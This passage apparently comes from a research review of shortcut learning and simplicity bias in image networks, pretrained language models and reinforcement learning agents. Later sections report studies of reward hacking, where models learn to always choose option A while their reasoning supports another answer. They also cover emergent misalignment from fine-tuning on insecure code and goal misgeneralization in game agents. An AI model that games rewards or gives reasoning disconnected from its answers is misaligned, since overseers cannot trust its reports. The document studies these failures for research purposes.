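They also measured how much of the variation in the images each feature explained before training. Colour explained 25.4% and digit class 16.6%. The real difference is probably much larger, because colour and digit class agree 90% of the time, so colour alone would make digit class appear to explain about 16.3%.

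The examples' gradients were still grouped by colour after training with full batches, but were grouped by digit after training with mini-batches of 128. Test accuracy was 97.1% with full batches and 98.1% with mini-batches. This difference is weak evidence about reliance, because it is small and the test images had the same mix of colours and digits as the training images. The researchers' more relevant finding was that shortcut bias on this dataset fell as they reduced the batch size.

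Mini-batches probably would not have the same effect in an exact tie. In the model, the gradient of an example that follows the core feature points partly against the shortcut. This makes sense for a digit in the wrong colour, but an exact tie has no such examples. Shah and colleagues trained with mini-batches, and their networks still relied entirely on the linear feature.

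## Simplicity measured by description length and by the number of solutions

Explanations based on training dynamics attribute a network's choice of feature to the route gradient descent takes through the possible weight settings. A rival explanation is based on how many settings implement each rule. If far more of them implement "use colour" than "use shape", even picking at random among the settings that fit the training data would usually produce a network that uses colour.

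### How often random weights produce each rule

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, measured how often random weights produce each function in a small ReLU network with seven input bits and one output bit. The network has 128 possible inputs, so there are 2^128 possible functions, or about 3 × 10^38. The researchers drew up to ten billion random weight settings, and some functions appeared many times. If all functions were equally likely, there would almost certainly have been no repeats. They estimated that the functions' probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude.

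The most frequent functions were all simple. The usual formal measure of simplicity here is *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that outputs a given string. For this network, the string is the list of its 128 answers. A very short program can print 128 zeros, but a program that prints 128 random coin flips usually has to contain the whole sequence. No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity for every string, so Valle Pérez and colleagues estimated it with a measure based on file compression.

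They explain the pattern with a bound from information theory:

p(f) ≲ 2^(−aK(f) + b).

Here p(f) is the probability that random weights implement the function f, and K(f) is the estimated complexity of f. The constants a and b depend on the network but not on f. If a is 1, each extra bit of complexity halves the maximum probability.

The bound has a limited scope:

- It applies to weights drawn at random, not to weights that training has adjusted.
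- It is an upper limit, so a simple function can still be rare.
- It requires that the mapping from weights to functions is itself simple and that many weight settings give the same function.
- It doesn't prove that a network favours simple functions. It gives the form that such a bias would take, which is why the counting experiment was needed.

To apply this to trained networks, Valle Pérez and colleagues assume that gradient descent picks roughly uniformly among the weight settings that make no training errors. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, use Bayes' rule to show that the probability of ending up with a function f that fits the training labels is p(f) divided by the total probability of all functions that fit. If two functions both fit, the ratio of their probabilities is therefore the same after training as before, so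 the training data would not influence which of the two the network learns.

The bound is more useful for comparing two individual rules than for comparing one rule with a large group. "Use colour" may be far more likely than any particular complicated rule, but the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K, which offsets their falling individual probabilities. Mingard and colleagues found that ordinary random networks produced functions of low and high complexity about equally often overall.

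### Flatness, basins and paths

Scimeca and colleagues looked for signs that solutions based on the preferred features are more abundant. A ResNet20 trained on their ambiguous images would mostly follow colour. To get networks that followed shape, size or orientation, they trained on images showing every combination of the features, labelled by the feature they wanted the network to follow. They trained the colour network the same way, so that each network had the same amount of data. They then compared the weight settings around these solutions in three ways.

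First, they moved the weights in random directions and recorded the loss on the ambiguous images. The loss rose slowly around the colour solution and steeply around the orientation solution. The differences were smaller on the face photographs, and one contradicted the expected order, because the loss rose more steeply around the gender solution than around the age solution although networks prefer gender to age.

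Flatness is also an unreliable guide to how abundant solutions are. As Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) note in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, it is well known that multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 can leave a network's answers unchanged while changing many measures of flatness.

Second, Scimeca and colleagues perturbed each solution by a random amount, retrained the network on the ambiguous images for 50 epochs, and checked which feature it followed. Networks perturbed from the colour solution returned to colour even after large perturbations, while those perturbed from the other solutions switched to colour more often as the perturbation grew. The distance at which networks stop returning to a solution's feature measures the size of that solution's *basin of attraction*.

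Small differences in this distance could correspond to enormous differences in volume. With 100,000 weights, increasing the radius of a ball by 1% multiplies its volume by about 10^432. But the test retrains the networks with gradient descent, so a wide basin could also mean that training dynamics favour colour.

Third, the researchers found curved paths between pairs of solutions along which the loss on the ambiguous images stayed near zero. Networks on the path from colour to orientation relied on colour until close to the orientation end. On the path from ethnicity to gender, networks also relied on ethnicity for a longer section than on gender. Each path is a single curve through a space with very many dimensions, so this is weak evidence about volume.

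Fan and colleagues estimated the volume around a solution by measuring how far they could move from it in 500 random directions before the loss passed a threshold. They compared networks trained on small sets of digits or photographs with networks trained on larger sets. Both fitted the small sets, but the networks trained on more data were more accurate on new images. Measured by loss on the small set, these more accurate networks occupied much smaller regions. Training on the small set had found the larger regions, as the abundance explanation predicts. In modular arithmetic and a task with spiral-shaped data, however, training sometimes found the smaller region.

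### The smallest network that learns each feature

Scimeca and colleagues attribute the abundance of colour solutions to colour's low Kolmogorov complexity. To estimate each feature's complexity, they trained ResNet20s with different numbers of channels on that feature alone, then counted the parameters (adjustable numbers) in the smallest network that got below 1% training error.

| Feature | Preference in ResNet20 | Parameters needed | Size of basin |
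|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 1st | 1,200 | 1st |
| Size | 2nd | 4,600 | 3rd |
| Shape | 3rd | 17,600 | 2nd |
| Orientation | 4th | more than 273,000 | 4th |

The parameter counts rank the four features in the same order as the networks' preferences. Four features can be ranked in 24 ways, so this match is unlikely to be a coincidence, though it comes from only one set of features. The basins rank shape ahead of size, unlike the networks, so the measure meant to reflect the number of solutions matches the preferences less well than the measure of complexity.

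Parameter count is a crude substitute for Kolmogorov complexity. It depends on the type of network, and it measures the smallest network that gradient descent can train, which may be larger than the smallest one that could represent the feature. The first three counts also increase by a factor of nearly four each time. Doubling the number of channels roughly quadruples the parameter count, so the researchers probably tried only a few widths. If so, the true minimum for the size feature could be anywhere between 1,200 and 4,600 parameters.

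Using the counts in the bound doesn't give sensible limits either. With a = 1 and one bit per parameter, the limit for size would be about 10^1023 times lower than for colour, yet ResNet20 relied on size to some extent. None of the networks learned orientation to the required accuracy. Like the vehicles in MNIST-CIFAR, it may have been less predictive in practice, which could also explain why it came last.

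### Learning as compression

Marty and colleagues treat learning as two-part compression, in which the best rule minimizes the total of the bits needed to state it and the extra bits needed to account for its errors. They use this total to predict how a network's reliance on different features changes with the amount of data.

Suppose a shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and is right 95% of the time, while the core rule takes 1,000 bits and is always right. If the code assigns a probability of 95% to the shortcut's answer, encoding a label costs log₂(1/0.95) = 0.074 bits when the shortcut is right and log₂(1/0.05) = 4.32 bits when it is wrong. The average is

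0.95 × 0.074 + 0.05 × 4.32 = 0.286 bits per label.

The core rule costs 900 bits more to describe, so it becomes cheaper after 900/0.286, or about 3,140 examples. The more predictive the shortcut, the more data it takes:

| How often the shortcut is right | Extra bits per label | Examples before the core rule is cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.286 | about 3,140 |
| 99% | 0.081 | about 11,100 |
| 99.9% | 0.011 | about 78,900 |
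| 100% | 0 | never |

The last row is the exact tie.

This calculation also connects a rule's description length to how many weight settings implement it. If a fraction 2^(−L) of random weight settings implements a rule of L bits, the rule with the shortest total description length is also the one with the highest posterior probability.

Marty and colleagues tested the theory on small fully connected networks trained to classify whether a handwritten digit was at least 5. In one experiment, the digit always predicted the right label, and its colour predicted it 75% of the time. Networks trained on small datasets relied on colour, and those trained on larger ones relied on the digit.

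In the other experiment, the core feature, the digit, gave the right label only 85% of the time. The colours meant different things in different images, but a watermark showed which meaning applied, so colour and watermark together determined the label. To use them, a network had to memorise 100 watermark patterns. Networks relied on the digit most at intermediate dataset sizes and switched to the watermark with more data.

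The researchers varied how noisy the features were and how many watermarks there were, and found a correlation of 0.976 between the predicted and observed dataset sizes at which the switch occurred. The networks switched gradually, whereas the theory predicts an abrupt switch because it covers only rules that use separate sets of features.

To estimate a rule's description length, Marty and colleagues trained networks on data where only the relevant feature was informative. They started with a few examples, tested the network on the next batch, added that batch to the training data, and repeated. The description length is the total extra loss before the network has fully learned the feature, so a "simple" feature is one that a network learns from few examples. Predicting which feature a network will rely on from tests of each feature alone is still a real achievement, but this measure of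 simplicity already includes the effects of training. It also depends on what the network had already learned, and Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining reduces the description length of complex features.

### The same features under different architectures

Kolmogorov complexity depends on the programming language, but only up to a constant number of bits. When two features differ in complexity by less than that constant, the choice of language can decide which is simpler. Similarly, a neural network's architecture can decide which feature is simpler for that network.

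In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) measured the complexity of functions computed by networks with random weights. Nearly all the ReLU networks computed simple functions, whatever their depth or the size of their weights. With tanh, sine or Gaussian activation functions, complexity rose sharply with depth and weight size. Layer normalization, which rescales the activations in each layer, and residual connections, which let signals bypass layers, made the functions simpler, while width had no effect on complexity.

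Teney and colleagues then trained two-layer networks on images of a digit next to a coloured band. The digit's value and the colour's intensity both predicted the training label. They multiplied the input to each activation function by a constant; larger constants raise the complexity of random tanh, sine and Gaussian networks. With small constants, the networks learned colour more easily. Accuracy on the digit was highest at intermediate constants and fell at larger ones. Changing only the architecture can therefore change which feature a network relies on, even with the same training data.

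*Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* builds on this work and attributes the bias mainly to ReLU activations. In its experiments, a specially fitted activation function made networks rely more on the photographs in an ambiguous set of digits and photographs. For ordinary image classification, the same fitting method improved little on ReLU, and when it started from ReLU, it produced a smoothed version of ReLU. A preference for simple functions thus seems to suit ordinary image classification, even though it encourages shortcuts when the simple feature is the wrong one.

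These measures of complexity are hard to apply to large networks. Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, made the activation functions in a CLIP model smoother, which should make the model simpler. A standard measure, based on how much the output changes from one image to another, hardly changed. Their own measure, which compares sensitivity to coarse and fine detail, rose from 1.59 to 2.42. Whether one large network is simpler than another can therefore depend on the measure as well as the architecture.

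### Separating abundance from training dynamics

Description length, abundance and training dynamics can give three different predictions even in the two-weight model described earlier. Its inputs are (4y, y), so either number determines the label y, but the first is four times as large. "Use the first number" and "use the second" are equally short rules, so description length predicts no preference between them.

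If we draw both weights from the same Gaussian distribution and keep only the pairs that classify the training data correctly, we keep the pairs with 4w₁ + w₂ > 0. On the conflict example (4, −1), a pair follows the first number if 4w₁ − w₂ > 0. The boundaries of the two conditions meet at an angle of 28°, so 1 − 28/180, or 84%, of the pairs we keep follow the first number. Gradient descent that starts from zero always finds a pair that follows the first number, so in this example the number of solutions explains most of the preference and training strengthens it.

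Changing the architecture doesn't cleanly separate these explanations. Mingard and colleagues made random tanh networks less biased towards simple functions by increasing the spread of their starting weights. When trained, these networks learned more complex functions, and a calculation based on the random networks predicted the main trends. This is good evidence that abundance matters, but larger starting weights also change the gradients, and so does changing the activation function.

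A cleaner comparison keeps the architecture fixed and removes gradient descent. In *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, Peleg and Hein (2024) drew random weights until they had 2,000 networks that correctly classified 16 images of 0s and 7s. These networks had an average test accuracy of 82.8%, against 96.3% for networks trained by gradient descent. Chiang and colleagues had earlier found the two methods similar, but Peleg and Hein showed that the trained networks in that study had started from unsuitable weights. Applying gradient descent to random networks that already fitted the data almost always improved their test accuracy. So gradient descent doesn't simply pick a typical solution, at least with so few examples.

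The accuracy gap between a typical solution and one found by gradient descent shrinks with more training data. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) studied networks whose weights could only be +1 or −1, and used a method from statistical physics to estimate how many weight settings gave each level of accuracy. For their basic network on handwritten digits, the typical solution was 30.2 percentage points less accurate with 30 training images and 13.5 points less accurate with 600. This may not extend to exactly tied features, because extra examples can't rule out a network that perfectly follows one of them.

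*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves that a linear shortcut can compete with an XOR feature during training and eventually suppress it. Counting the final solutions doesn't predict this sequence or explain why the networks with a specially fitted activation function went back to relying mainly on the digits when training continued.

Peleg and Hein, like Pakman and colleagues, measured accuracy on ordinary test images, not which of two features a network followed. A direct test would be to draw random weights, keep the networks that fit an ambiguous training set, and give those networks conflict examples. If they followed colour as often as trained networks do, the abundance of colour-following solutions would be enough to explain the preference. If they followed it much less often, training would have to account for the difference. The test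 is practical only with very small training sets, because the chance that random weights fit the data falls rapidly with each added example. Peleg and Hein used at most 32 training images.

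## Experiments on pretrained language models

A language model usually learns in two stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict words in a very large body of text. Developers then fine-tune it, or train it further on a particular task. After pretraining, the weights carry information about vocabulary, grammar and meaning, so the model may need only a few examples to learn a feature that would be hard to learn from random weights.

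A pretrained model can still rely on the wrong feature, as BERT does when it uses word overlap to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, point out that this shortcut was right for only 90% of the training examples it applied to. Who did what to whom in a sentence can be decoded from BERT's activations with over 90% accuracy, and BERT could have used that information to identify the exceptions. Lovering and colleagues propose that whether a model uses the core feature depends on how easy that feature is to extract compared with the shortcut, and on how many training examples contradict the shortcut.

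### Measuring extractability in bits

A probe's accuracy is a poor guide to how easy a feature is to extract. Probes might reach 99% accuracy on two features even if one took 50 training examples and the other 50,000. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed a measure that also counts this effort. It is the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the model's representations of the inputs. Without a classifier, each yes-or-no label takes one bit. As in the procedure that Marty and colleagues used, a classifier trains on a growing set of labels, and its predictions are used to encode each new batch. If the feature is easy to extract, the classifier soon predicts it with near certainty, and the remaining labels take almost no bits.

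Lovering and colleagues divided the shortcut's description length by the core feature's, so a ratio above 1 means that the core feature is easier to learn. They updated all of the model's weights when training the classifier, so their measure reflects how quickly fine-tuning can learn each feature alone, which is close to the learning times that Wolnitza and Dellen compared.

The result also depends on the classifier. Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues argue in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias* (2021) that researchers should pick the best classifier for each representation, using a score that penalizes unnecessary complexity. By this score, fastText, a simpler set of word representations, was better than BERT for some grammatical tasks, so more sophisticated pretraining doesn't make every feature easier to extract.

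### How many counterexamples a model needs

Lovering and colleagues sorted examples into four groups:

| | Shortcut present | Shortcut absent |
|---|---|---|
| Core feature present | Label 1, in training | Label 1, in tests only |
| Core feature absent | Label 0, 0% to 50% of training data | Label 0, in training |

If every training example has both features or neither, each feature predicts the label perfectly. Examples with only the shortcut are counterexamples, because a model that relies on the shortcut gets them wrong.

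The first tests used a small recurrent network with no pretraining. Its inputs were sequences of ten numbers, and the shortcut was the presence of the number 2, with a description length of about 0.4 thousand bits. There were four core features:

| Core feature | Description length, thousands of bits |
|---|---|
| The sequence contains a 1 | 0.29 |
| The first two numbers are equal | 176 |
| Any two neighbouring numbers are equal | 242 |
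| The first and last numbers are equal | 398 |

When the core feature was the presence of a 1, the network made no errors with counterexamples in just 0.1% of the data (200 out of 200,000). When the network had to compare the first and last numbers, it kept relying on the shortcut even when counterexamples made up a large share of the data.

The larger description lengths are best read as a ranking, because those for the last two features exceed the 200 thousand bits needed to send the 200,000 labels without a classifier. Lovering and colleagues attribute the excess to overfitting. The four features also leave a wide range of difficulty untested, between a core feature that is slightly easier than the shortcut and one that is hundreds of times harder.

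Their tests on English sentences covered more of the range. The models had to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones in 20 datasets built from three grammatical rules. In one dataset, the core feature was whether the verb agreed with its subject, and the shortcut was whether the noun just before the verb was singular. Both are present in "The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman", but only the shortcut remains if "wound" is changed to "wounds".

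The researchers fine-tuned four pretrained models (BERT, RoBERTa, T5 and GPT-2) and a recurrent network that used pretrained GloVe word vectors. For each dataset, they found the lowest share of counterexamples at which each model classified the test sentences almost perfectly. The easier the core feature was relative to the shortcut, the smaller this share tended to be. The rank correlation was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5, −0.58 for the GloVe network and −0.50 for GPT-2, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship. The GloVe result is harder to interpret because that network could learn the core feature on its own in only 11 of the 20 datasets.

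When the core feature was easier to extract than the shortcut, the pretrained models could use it correctly without any counterexamples. So when both features predict the label perfectly, their relative extractability helps predict which one a model will use. Lovering and colleagues acknowledge that extractability may not be the cause, and suggest changing it with an intermediate round of training to see whether that changes which feature the model uses.

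### The effect of more pretraining

Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, varied the amount of pretraining. They paired four linguistic features with five surface features to make 20 ambiguous tasks. In one task, every positive example had a main verb ending in "-ing" and the word "the" before "a". They then tested the models on sentences where the two features disagreed.

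Warstadt et al. (2020) pretrained versions of RoBERTa on between 1 million and 1 billion words and compared them with the public RoBERTa-base, which was pretrained on about 30 billion. When trained on one feature at a time, most of the models could learn both linguistic and surface features almost perfectly. When a linguistic and a surface feature both predicted the training labels perfectly, the models pretrained on up to a billion words mostly relied on the surface feature. Only RoBERTa-base showed a consistent bias toward linguistic features, and even it often relied on the surface feature.

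Models with more pretraining also needed fewer counterexamples to switch:

| Words of pretraining | Share of counterexamples at which the linguistic feature began to win |
|---|---|
| 1 million | no full switch, even at 1% |
| 10 million or 100 million | between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| about 30 billion | already mixed at 0% |

The outcome also depended on the features. Most models made little use of sentence length, even when no examples contradicted it, but strongly favoured title case. RoBERTa-base often ignored the word "the" even when that word predicted every label.

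Warstadt and colleagues conclude that models learn to represent linguistic features early, and much later learn that those features matter. But a model can reach near-perfect accuracy on each feature alone and still need far more examples for some features than for others. Pretraining may simply keep making the linguistic features easier to extract, which would fit Lovering and colleagues' account. Measuring description lengths at each stage of pretraining could help decide between the two explanations. Warstadt and colleagues also used smaller models for the smaller amounts of text, which complicates the interpretation.

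*Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), a report on a competition to pretrain models on limited data, used the same tasks and found that most entries also preferred surface features. A few did much better, and one of them, ELC-BERT, sometimes showed a stronger preference for linguistic features than the much larger Llama 2. Architecture and training method can therefore partly make up for limited training text.

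### Ambiguous examples in a prompt

A language model can also learn a task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) prompted two versions of GPT-3 with 16 labelled examples that fitted two rules equally well. For example, positive film reviews might have the label 1 and negative restaurant reviews the label 0. The model's label for a positive restaurant review then shows whether it is following sentiment or topic.

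Both the base model and the version trained to follow instructions strongly favoured sentiment over features such as length or punctuation, but they differed on tasks that involved comparing two texts. When the labels could be predicted from either the logical relation between two sentences or their genre (government documents or fiction), the base model followed genre on 87.9% of examples where the two conflicted, compared with 28.7% for the instruction-trained version. Instruction training may explain the difference, but the two versions also had different pretraining data.

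Si and colleagues then tried to steer the instruction-trained model towards the features it tended to neglect. Averaged over all the tasks, it followed those features on 30.5% of conflict examples without any help. The interventions had these effects:

| Change to the prompt | Followed the neglected feature |
|---|---|
| None | 30.5% |
| Half the examples replaced by ones that contradict the other feature | 51.6% |
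| An instruction naming the feature | 54.7% |
| Labels that describe the feature, such as "short" and "long" | 54.9% |
| An explanation after each example | 64.3% |

When eight of the 16 examples were counterexamples, the model was still close to an even split between the features. Words that pointed to the intended feature worked at least as well. Descriptive labels raised the model's use of that feature from 28.7% to 95.5% when it was telling government documents from fiction, but slightly lowered it for word overlap. The model seems partly to recognize a familiar task from the prompt, so the examples influence it less than they would in training. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) similarly adds a plain-language description of the task as a training signal during fine-tuning.

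Results from prompts may not carry over to fine-tuning. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025), Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues gave models the same information either in the prompt or through fine-tuning, and found that the models often generalized more flexibly from the prompt.

### Reinforcement learning on GPT-2

In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) repeated Lovering and colleagues' test with reinforcement learning. They gave GPT-2 the start of a film review, usually with a short prefix, and let it write the rest. The model earned more reward for positive text when the core feature was present, and for negative text when it was absent. A separate language model scored the sentiment.

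The table shows the share of counterexamples needed for high reward on prompts with the shortcut alone, in four of the six tasks:

| Core feature | Shortcut | Ratio of description lengths | Counterexamples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hyphen at the start | An even number of spaces | 5.64 | none |
| "Film" instead of "movie" | The word "a" before it | 0.65 | 1% |
| A rating of at least 6 out of 10 | The word "review" after the rating | 0.57 | 5% |
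| An even number of spaces | A hyphen at the start | 0.19 | 50% |

The first and last tasks use the same two features with their roles swapped. Without counterexamples, the two tasks have essentially the same training data, and a model that follows the hyphen succeeds at one and fails at the other.

The 50% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. At that rate, half the training prompts have only the shortcut, a quarter have neither feature and a quarter have both. A model that always writes negative text is therefore right on three-quarters of the prompts, including every counterexample. In this task, Cruz and colleagues saw reward drop sharply on prompts with both features. They suggest that the model had learned to always write negative text, and so had stopped relying on the shortcut without learning to use the core feature.

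The researchers also discarded runs in which the model failed to earn high reward on prompts with neither feature. They considered this realistic because developers usually keep a fine-tuned model only if it has improved. However, the results describe only the runs that passed this filter, and a model that always writes negative text would pass it.

Results were mixed on prompts with only the core feature, which never appeared in training. In the rating task, more counterexamples led to higher reward on these prompts. When the hyphen was the core feature, reward was high even without counterexamples. In most of the other tasks, counterexamples didn't reliably help. A model may learn the right response to each of the three kinds of prompt it has seen without learning that the core feature alone determines the reward.

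Cruz and colleagues found a similar relationship between extractability and reward in GPT-2 large, and in a second task where the model had to control the toxicity of its text. For GPT-2 large, they reused the description lengths from the smaller model.

### Why a small head start can grow

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own outputs, so a strategy that it rarely tries earns little reinforcement. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, analysed a simple model of this effect. The agent follows strategy i with probability wᵢ and earns an average reward of rᵢ from it. Training changes only the probabilities. If two strategies earn the same reward r, and R is the average reward over all strategies, then

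rate of change of log(w₁/w₂) = (w₁ − w₂)(r − R).

If no strategy earns more than r, this is positive whenever the first strategy starts out more common than the second and some other strategy earns less than r. Suppose an agent initially uses a shortcut 20% of the time, the intended method 10% of the time and a method that earns nothing the other 70%. The shortcut and the intended method both earn a reward of 1. By the time the average reward reaches 0.99, the agent uses the shortcut about 14 times as often as the intended method, up from twice as often at the start.

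These figures are only illustrative, because real training also changes the strategies themselves. But they show why a model's starting tendencies, which come largely from pretraining, could have a large effect when two strategies are tied.

### When the correct answer is always A

Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, turned school mathematics word problems into questions with four options and always put the correct answer at A, so a model could get every training question right either by solving the problem or by choosing the first option. They used reinforcement learning to train ten models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, with between 0.5 billion and 14 billion parameters, then tested them on 135 new problems with the answers in random positions.

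Many of the models learned to choose answer A. Qwen2.5-1.5B chose it 99% of the time and got 26% of the problems right, which is about chance. After training on the same questions with shuffled answers, it got 67% right. Llama 3.1 8B chose A 94% of the time and got 31% right, while the larger Qwen models stayed accurate and rarely used the shortcut. Size alone therefore doesn't explain which models relied on it.

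The order of training probably favoured the shortcut. The models first learned to answer with a letter alone, then to give the letter before their reasoning, and finally to reason before answering. In the early stages they had to choose an answer before writing out any working, which made arithmetic much harder to use than position.

Many models could still do the arithmetic. In one problem, Qwen2.5-3B correctly worked out that one drink cost $2 more than another, which was option D, and then chose A. Mishra and colleagues used another language model to judge how often the reasoning supported the correct answer but the chosen option was wrong:

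| Model | Trained on shuffled answers | Correct answer always at A | After further training on shuffled answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 11.4% | 42.7% | 25.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 5.7% | 65.9% | 0.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2.5% | 5.4% | 0.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.2% | 29.1% | 11.1% |

A model that always chooses A is wrong on about 75% of shuffled questions, so 65.9% means Qwen2.5-3B's reasoning was right on most of the questions the model answered incorrectly. A stricter check, using only the last number in the reasoning, gave 19.3%. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but both measures show a large increase. Training had changed how the model chose its answer but left much of its mathematical ability intact.

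The preference for A extended to other subjects. On 50 general-knowledge questions, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 77% of the time, compared with 27% after training on shuffled answers. When asked to choose between earning money by killing people and earning it through honest work, it chose killing in 84% of 50 samples if that was option A and in none if it was option B, so it was following the answer's position rather than its content.

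After 200 more training steps with shuffled answers, some models returned almost to normal on the mathematics problems. But two of the three Qwen2.5-1.5B runs still chose A on about 84% of the general-knowledge questions, and the model still chose killing in 70% of samples when killing was option A. A few counterexamples can prevent a model from learning some shortcuts, but removing a shortcut it has already learned may take more varied data.

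### Evidence from larger models

The description-length experiments cover only BERT, GPT-2 and other models of their generation. GPT-3 is much larger, but Si and colleagues tested it only with prompts. No study in this section trained a current frontier model on two perfectly predictive features and then tested it on conflict examples. Recent work on models with 7 to 32 billion parameters is relevant, but most of it measures something slightly different.

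In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer factual and mathematical questions using web search and a Python interpreter. In one run, every factual question carried a tag resembling a web index reference, so both the tag and the type of question indicated when to search. When the researchers later added the tag to simple mathematics problems, the model searched on 40.1% of them, compared with 0.9% without the tag. It still didn't search on most of the tagged problems, so it had not come to rely on the tag alone.

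The effect depended on the tag's meaning. Tags associated with programming, attached to the same factual questions, increased searches on mathematics problems by at most 3.5 percentage points. Both kinds of tag are short and should be easy to detect, so extractability alone probably can't explain the difference. The model may have linked the web tag to searching so readily because pretraining had already associated the two.

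When another cue was used, an instruction about how to format the answer, the effect persisted if the cue and search occurred together in 80% of cases but almost disappeared at 70%. Yang and colleagues ran each condition only once, so the threshold is uncertain. The reward also depended only on the final answer, and an unnecessary search often didn't lower it. Penalizing unnecessary searches almost eliminated them.

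In *Of Chains and Gains* (2026), Li, Zhu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning can teach models that rate image quality to use text cues correlated with the ratings, even when the text has nothing to do with quality. Models trained with the same text, uncorrelated with the ratings, were unaffected.

In *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter coding model, the largest model in these studies, on code with hidden security flaws. Such training can make a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions, which is called *emergent misalignment*. They explain this effect as shortcut learning: every training example combines the task of writing insecure code with the persona of a malicious programmer, so the model learns both. Earlier experiments support this explanation,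 because the same code didn't have the broader effect when it was presented for educational purposes.

This differs from a choice between colour and shape because the model can learn both the task and the persona. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues found the direction in which the weights changed most during ordinary fine-tuning, then trained again while blocking changes in that direction. This removed the harmful answers and kept 98% of the performance gained on the task. The method assumes that the persona produces a stronger and more consistent training signal than the task, so it may not work for subtler shortcuts.

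The model's state before fine-tuning also seems to matter for this effect. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that they could use a model's activations on test questions before fine-tuning to predict how misaligned its answers to them would be afterwards.

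## Experiments on reinforcement learning agents with two possible goals

Training a language model takes so much compute that most experiments on them compare only a handful of runs. Agents that play simple games need far less, so researchers can train hundreds of them. Researchers can also build some levels in which two goals always coincide and others in which they differ.

Most of the agents described here learned by proximal policy optimization (PPO). A neural network takes in an image of the game and outputs a probability for each possible action (the *actor*) and an estimate of the reward still to come (the *critic*). Training makes an action more likely if it led to more reward than the critic had estimated, and less likely if it led to less. It also adjusts the critic's estimates to be more accurate. Langosco and colleagues trained their agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 randomly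 generated levels, too many for an agent to succeed by memorising sequences of moves.

Researchers infer a trained agent's goal by putting it in levels where the two goals conflict and recording which one it reaches. They need one control for agents that die or get stuck, which may simply have lost the ability to play, and another for agents that may run into one object by accident while heading for the other.

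Langosco and colleagues also give a formal test for whether behaviour is goal-directed. It compares how probable an agent's path is under two models, one that steers towards a target and one that reacts to its immediate surroundings by a fixed rule. On a small grid, the test gave a probability of 99.99% that a path to the goal's old location was goal-directed, and 7% for a path that mostly wandered at random. The researchers scripted these paths, so the result doesn't show that the test works on trained networks, and they acknowledge that it quickly becomes impractical in larger environments. Their definition of goal misgeneralization also requires low reward, but *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that they never define how low, and in practice researchers mostly count outcomes.

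### Running past the coin

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a game in which a character starts at the far left of a level and has to get past obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. Only the coin earns reward. Langosco and colleagues trained agents with the coin always against the right-hand wall, then moved it to random places. The agents generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

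An agent can collect the coin in most levels while hardly pursuing it. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun*, and their agent collected the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. A policy that picked at random among moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right collected it in 55.50%. The trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava, which may account for the difference. In one level it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

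Langosco and colleagues used a different baseline, the rate at which an agent would hit an invisible coin. When they placed the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels, agents missed it much less often in the test levels, and higher percentages reduced the misses further. Judging by Armstrong and colleagues' simple policy, an agent that always ran right would lose only about 1% of the available reward on the training set with 2% random placement, but this was enough to change what the agents learned.

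"Run to the end" could mean moving right or heading for the wall, since the two go together in training. To separate them, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent went through the wall all 114 times it reached it, but the critic's value estimate peaked just before the wall and then fell. In a separate comparison of 950 images, the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was visible. So the actor had learned to move right while the critic had learned to value the wall, even though they share most of their network. This makes it hard to attribute a single goal to the network.

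### Cheese, gems and keys

In the first of two maze tasks, Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse to reach cheese that was always in the top right corner. When they moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the corner. They also trained agents with the cheese placed randomly in a region around the corner. As this region grew, agents did better on fully random mazes, but they kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

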